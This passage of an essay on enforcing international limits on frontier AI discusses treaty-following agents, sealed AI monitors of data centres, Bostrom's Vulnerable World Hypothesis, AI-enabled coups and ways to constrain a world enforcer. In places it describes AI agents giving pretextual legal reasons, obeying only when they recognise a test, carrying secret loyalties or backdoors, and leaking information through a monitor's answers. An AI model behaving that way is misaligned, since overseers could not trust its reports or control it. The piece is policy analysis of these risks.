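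But the paper covers only agents that states deploy, while private companies do most frontier research. A government that wanted to cheat could also run an agent without the restriction. The paper suggests that states could publish the treaty text and the hidden instructions their agents receive, but it notes that rivals would still have to verify that the deployed agents use them. That brings back the problem of inspecting data centres.

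The agents would also need to be honest and good at legal reasoning. The paper describes an experiment in which researchers anonymously entered AI-written arguments in the 2025 Jessup competition, an international law contest for students. The judges gave them average to superior marks, with a few near-perfect scores, but found the legal analysis weak. Newer models are probably better at legal analysis, but honesty may be harder to improve. The legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis found that AI models could correctly describe how to establish a rule of customary international law, but had not used that method to reach their own answers. A treaty-following agent could similarly give a convincing legal reason for an action that it had chosen on other grounds. It might also obey the treaty only when it recognised that it was being tested.

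The United States and China would not need to trust each other's AI if each used its own to check the other's data centres. An American monitor that was secretly loyal to the United States should still report Chinese breaches, and a Chinese monitor loyal to China should still report American ones. To prevent spying, the monitors could run in sealed computers that release only a short answer, much like the guarded centres that Baker and colleagues describe. Years earlier, the researcher Carl Shulman proposed similar machine inspectors that could see everything but report only violations.

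Nobody could smuggle out a model through one yes-or-no answer a day, because sending a trillion adjustable numbers, stored at eight bits each, would take about 22 billion years. But a short description of a better training method might need only a thousand bits, which would take less than three years to send, so the centres would have to control even the timing and frequency of answers.

The accused country could still claim that the monitor's report was false. An alarm should therefore lead to a check that people from both sides can follow, such as counting chips or repeating part of a training run. Governments could then use AI to decide where to look without having to trust its findings. These checks would not help if the monitor missed a breach, and neither government could be certain that even its own monitor was acting in its interest.

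Most other countries could not build a frontier AI monitor and would have to rely on someone else's. For them, a simple program whose code every member could examine might be more useful than a powerful American or Chinese model, because more governments would trust its findings, even though it would detect fewer breaches.

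## What dangers would a world enforcer create?

A body that could shut down any data centre for breaking a cap on training could also shut one down for some other reason. Most people who want such a body know this, but think the alternative is worse. Nick Bostrom has made their case most carefully.

### The case for a strong enforcer

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided one mostly through luck.

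He imagines a history in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A ban on nuclear physics would have failed, because people would have leaked the secret or rediscovered it. Some people would use such a bomb whatever the penalty. Even if only one person in a million would do so, that would be about 8,000 people today.

The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, or solve problems that need all states to cooperate, especially where national security is at stake. People's motives also vary widely. Many people act out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly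 as a result.

Bostrom pairs preventive policing with global governance because neither is enough alone. Police who could see everything would stop a private citizen from building a bomb, but a global authority would be needed to order two governments in an arms race to disarm. Some dangers would require both. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a single country that refused to monitor its citizens would put everyone else at risk.

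Bostrom uses a race to superintelligence as an example of a problem that is mainly between powerful actors. The leading developer may have to choose between launching an unsafe AI and losing its lead to someone more reckless. Global governance could in principle solve this without mass surveillance. But if better algorithms eventually let a few chips do the work of a data centre, dangerous AI would become more like the easy bomb, and the police would have to monitor people's homes.

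Bostrom describes what the most intensive policing might look like. Everybody would wear a device with cameras and microphones, which he gave the deliberately Orwellian name "freedom tag". AI would interpret the recordings, and officers would step in when it flagged something suspicious. The system would cost about $140 per person per year, or less than 1% of the world's GDP in total.

Bostrom does not recommend building it. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He argues only that the hypothesis gives a reason for stronger policing and global governance, and that this reason gets stronger as the hypothesis becomes more likely. He says very little in the paper about the drawbacks and does not judge whether the benefits outweigh them. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a research profile from the careers charity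 80,000 Hours, says it is a mistake to portray him as advocating a global surveillance state. His practical suggestions are modest, such as tracking key materials in biotechnology and vetting laboratory staff.

But Bostrom doubts that governments could wait for a danger to appear before building the institutions to deal with it. He suggests they could develop the surveillance in advance and leave most of it switched off, which he admits would be "turnkey totalitarianism". He also notes that, under his hypothesis, one dominant superpower could act as the enforcer by imposing its will on everyone else. In reply, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) questioned whether technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way, and warned against relying too heavily on governance.

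### Why a world state might not fall

In "Perpetual Peace" (1795), Immanuel Kant preferred separate states to a world government, even though separate states might go to war. He thought laws lose their force as a government's territory grows, so a universal monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" and then collapse into anarchy. He proposed a league of free states that would keep the peace among themselves, with no higher power to compel them.

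The economist Bryan Caplan worries that the despotism would not collapse. In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter published in 2008, he asks whether the totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century were short-lived by nature or by luck. Nazi Germany lost a war. The Soviet Union and China became much less brutal after Stalin and Mao died, because their successors did not want to rule the same way.

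Caplan argues that such a regime can last only if each generation of leaders believes in it. In an extract he posted on Econlib (2005), he says this is difficult while freer countries exist, because the regime must let its future leaders learn from those countries or fall dangerously behind, and what they learn weakens their faith in the system. A world state would have no rivals to fall behind, so it could keep its future leaders ignorant. Its subjects would also have nowhere to flee. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* makes this one of its main objections, since people could not "vote with their feet" against bad policies.

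Kant expected a world despotism to collapse because distant governments are weak. Cameras, instant communication and AI remove much of that weakness, so a world despotism today might last longer than the one he feared.

Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and then last at least another thousand. In the passage that 80,000 Hours quotes, his estimate falls to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not decrease, and rises to 25% if it falls to one. The 0.1% is low almost by definition, because a totalitarian world government can hardly exist alongside as many independent countries as there are now. The 25% includes futures in which a totalitarian state conquered everyone else, so the tyranny would have caused the unification. The 250-fold difference between the figures therefore cannot show how much a world government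 would increase the danger. A body that governments created by treaty, with limited powers, could be much less dangerous than either figure suggests.

Caplan also warned that unification might be a greater threat than the dangers it was meant to prevent. That judgement depends on how large those dangers are, and he thought most of them were tiny. He wrote on Econlib (2008) that nuclear war was the only threat that gave him pause in the book containing his chapter, which also covered AI. He added that readers whom the chapter made afraid for their own future were taking him too seriously.

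### Ruling without people's cooperation

A dictator needs soldiers, police and officials, and they sometimes refuse orders. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, but the special forces they relied on would not storm the Russian parliament. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, many of the soldiers he sent to the National Assembly were reluctant to use force, and within three hours legislators voted to end martial law.

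*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that a coup would need very few people if advanced AI did the work of soldiers and officials. The report considers AI systems that are better than top human experts at things like weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. Forethought, the research group that published it, thinks heads of state, military officials and leaders of frontier AI projects are the most likely to attempt a coup, and that one could succeed even in an established democracy.

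The report gives three reasons for concern: institutions could make their AI workforce loyal to one leader, somebody could give AI systems a secret loyalty that is hard to detect, or a few people could have exclusive access to the most powerful systems. Wiblin (2025), in *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group*, describes several ways to exploit these conditions. Plotters could turn an existing army against its government or build a private army of machines, and an elected leader could use AI to dismantle the checks on his power.

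Davidson and colleagues worry that AI could let a small group take power without much help. Caplan worries that a lack of outside rivals could let such a group keep it, since it was other countries that defeated Nazi Germany, Fascist Italy and imperial Japan. 80,000 Hours adds that AI might also solve the problem of succession, because a ruler could instruct a system to pursue the same goals after his death and keep copies of it to correct errors.

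An enforcer could combine these dangers if premise 5 is right. Suppose governments ban advanced AI for everyone except the body that enforces the ban. They would have deliberately given that body exclusive access, and whoever captured it would have better AI than anyone who might resist. An agency of human inspectors who count chips would be much less useful to a plotter, because it would still need thousands of people to cooperate and its member governments would keep their own armies.

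### Comparing the two risks

The forum post *Singleton* describes the trade-off. A world government would make most of the largest threats easier to manage, but a stable tyranny with the tools of mass surveillance would itself be one of them. An enforcer is worth having only if

(C₀ − C₁) × H > (T₁ − T₀) × K.

C₀ is the chance of a catastrophe without the enforcer, and C₁ is the chance with it. T₀ and T₁ are the chances of a lasting tyranny without and with the enforcer. H is the harm a catastrophe would do, and K is the harm a tyranny would do, counting both how bad each would be and how long it would last.

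In an example with invented numbers, an enforcer cuts the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 4% but raises the chance of tyranny from 1% to 5%. The catastrophe would do 10 units of harm a year for a century before civilisation recovered, or 1,000 units in total. The tyranny would do 5 units a year for as long as it lasted. The enforcer therefore removes an expected 60 units of harm from catastrophe, but the expected harm it adds depends on how long the tyranny would last.

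| How long the tyranny lasts | Expected harm removed | Expected harm added | Is the enforcer worth having? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **70 years** | 60 | 14 | Yes |
| **300 years** | 60 | 60 | Neither better nor worse |
| **1,000 years** | 60 | 200 | No |

The enforcer would be a good choice if the tyranny lasted about as long as the Soviet Union, but a terrible one if it lasted as long as the tyranny Caplan imagines. Whether to create the enforcer also depends on how well it would work. If it cut the chance of catastrophe only to 8%, it would remove just 20 units, and creating it would be a mistake if the tyranny lasted more than a century.

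Extinction changes the calculation because it is permanent. If the tyranny were permanent too, the enforcer in this example would be worth having unless the tyranny were more than one and a half times as bad as extinction. People disagree about whether it could be. 80,000 Hours thinks leaving billions of people under such a regime with little hope of escape could be as bad as extinction, or worse.

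Published estimates of the risk of tyranny lead to opposite conclusions about whether to create an enforcer. MIRI attributes to many experts an estimate of about 10% for the risk of catastrophe from superintelligence. If tyranny and catastrophe are equally bad, an enforcer that raised the chance of tyranny from 0.1% to 25%, as a careless reading of Caplan suggests, would be a mistake even if it removed the whole 10%. But 80,000 Hours puts the chance of stable totalitarianism over roughly the next century at only 0.3%, by multiplying a 25% chance that technology makes permanent rule possible, a 25% chance that someone attempts it and a 5% chance that they succeed. Even if an enforcer made that outcome ten times as likely, it would add less than three percentage points, so removing half of the 10% would justify creating one. 80,000 Hours is very unsure of all three numbers, and the last could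 easily be higher if a world enforcer already existed for someone to capture.

Tyranny could also arise without an enforcer. Someone who won a race to superintelligence might use it to rule everyone else, and most of the coups that Davidson and colleagues describe could happen without any international body. If the race carried a 6% chance of tyranny and the enforcer 5%, the enforcer would reduce both dangers. Bostrom similarly argues that a careful surveillance project begun in calm times might prevent a more dangerous one begun in a crisis. Hughes (2008), in *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks*, complained that people who study catastrophic risks dwell on the risks of government and forget those of anarchy.

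An enforcer could also make a catastrophe more likely, for instance if a great power went to war to prevent its creation. The alternatives to an enforcer include a coalition of states that remain independent, as well as an unrestrained race. If a coalition could remove most of the same risk, the extra safety from a single enforcer might be too small to justify the extra danger of tyranny.

### Limiting what the enforcer may do

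The most obvious protection is a narrow mandate. Bostrom would limit global governance to problems where failure would devastate civilisation, and preventive policing to acts that nearly everybody strongly opposes. For AI, the narrowest useful mandate is probably to register chips and stop training runs above a limit. A list of chip locations would not help a dictator find his critics, but records of what researchers write and say to each other would help greatly.

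A world enforcer's mandate would be hard to keep narrow. Anyone could see when an agency charged only with counting chips did something else, but the director of an agency charged with preventing dangerous AI could argue, perhaps correctly, that almost any new power was necessary. As better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed to build dangerous AI, the enforcer will come under pressure to take on the broader job, whatever its director wants.

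Governments could also divide control, so that the enforcer can act only when several members agree. Suppose it has five members. Each has a 10% chance of falling under the control of someone who would approve an abuse, and a 10% chance of wrongly refusing to approve a justified action. If these chances are independent, the rule for approval makes a very large difference:

| Approvals needed | Chance that members could abuse the power | Chance that members block a justified action |
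|---|---|---|
| **1 of 5** | 41% | 0.001% |
| **3 of 5** | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| **5 of 5** | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring three approvals works far better than either extreme. But the United States and China would probably each insist on a veto, which would make the enforcer safer but let either country block action against itself. The calculation fails if one event can corrupt several members at once. If all five relied on the same company's AI to judge the evidence, a single backdoor could mislead all of them. Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, which would make it harder to mislead every member at once.

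One proposal is for auditors to check AI systems for secret loyalties. A world enforcer would need similar checks on its staff and software, and somebody would have to check the auditors. Governments can avoid an endless chain of inspectors by having rivals such as the United States and China check each other, as they could with AI monitors. This would protect other countries less well than it protects the two rivals, who could agree to use the enforcer against a third country.

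Davidson and colleagues would also share frontier AI systems among several parties, so that no small group has sole access to them. That reduces the danger of misuse, but it creates more places from which the AI could escape human control. A government that wanted to guard against both dangers would have to prefer an enforcer without such AI, if that enforcer could still make countries comply with the agreement.

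The early Roman Republic put an expiry date on emergency power. The Senate could have a dictator appointed in an emergency, but his term lasted six months at most. The rule held for centuries, until Sulla took the office without a time limit in 82 BC. Julius Caesar later became dictator for life. Both men had armies personally loyal to them, so no one could use the law to remove them.

Modern legislatures more often renew emergency powers than lose control of them. The US Congress set several surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 to expire in 2005. It then made most of them permanent and kept extending the rest until they lapsed in 2020. An expiry date does force a debate, which gives opponents a chance to end a power that is no longer needed. But if a ban on superintelligence has a known end date, developers can prepare to start building it that day.

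Engineers could make an expiry date harder to ignore. Proposed licences for AI chips would stop a chip from working unless several countries renewed them, and the same licences could apply to the enforcer's own computers. A director who refused to step down would then lose his monitoring system within weeks, unless he had found a way around the licence.

### Would a safe enforcer be strong enough?

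The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues in *Bounding Power* (2007) that people are insecure both under anarchy, where nothing restrains other states, and under a single ruler whom nothing restrains. His alternative, which he calls "negarchy", is an arrangement in which the members bind one another without a ruler over them all.

His main historical example is the United States between the Constitution and the Civil War. The states gave up their separate foreign policies and much of their freedom to arm against each other, but kept their own militias. The federal army had only about 16,000 men in 1860. Power was spread widely enough that neither Washington nor any one state could easily conquer the rest. An AI agreement on this model would use inspectors, shared control of chips, or switches in each other's data centres to give each member the means to stop the others' largest training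 runs, without creating a central force that could govern them.

The American arrangement failed after about seventy years, when eleven southern states seceded in 1860 and 1861 and the small federal army could not stop them. The loyal states raised about two million men and won a war that killed more than 600,000 people. So a weak central government could still enforce the union, because the loyal states were strong and willing to fight. The United States and China could not settle a dispute about AI that way without risking nuclear war.

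The kind of strength an enforcer needs depends on the task, though. To stop a large training run, it has to find a building and cut off its power or chips, which doesn't require an army, a tax system or files on private citizens. A body with only those powers could probably stop such runs in most of the world today, and its members could still shut it down. It could not reliably stop a great power that had decided to leave the agreement. An enforcer able to do that would have to be stronger than the United States or China, and if someone captured it, no state could remove them.

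Even the limited body would become more dangerous as economies came to depend on AI, unless governments confined its power to chips used only for training. The balance of risks also depends on how many chips a dangerous project needs. If it needed so few that inspectors had to search homes, the surveillance would harm the people living under it no matter how votes were divided among member states.
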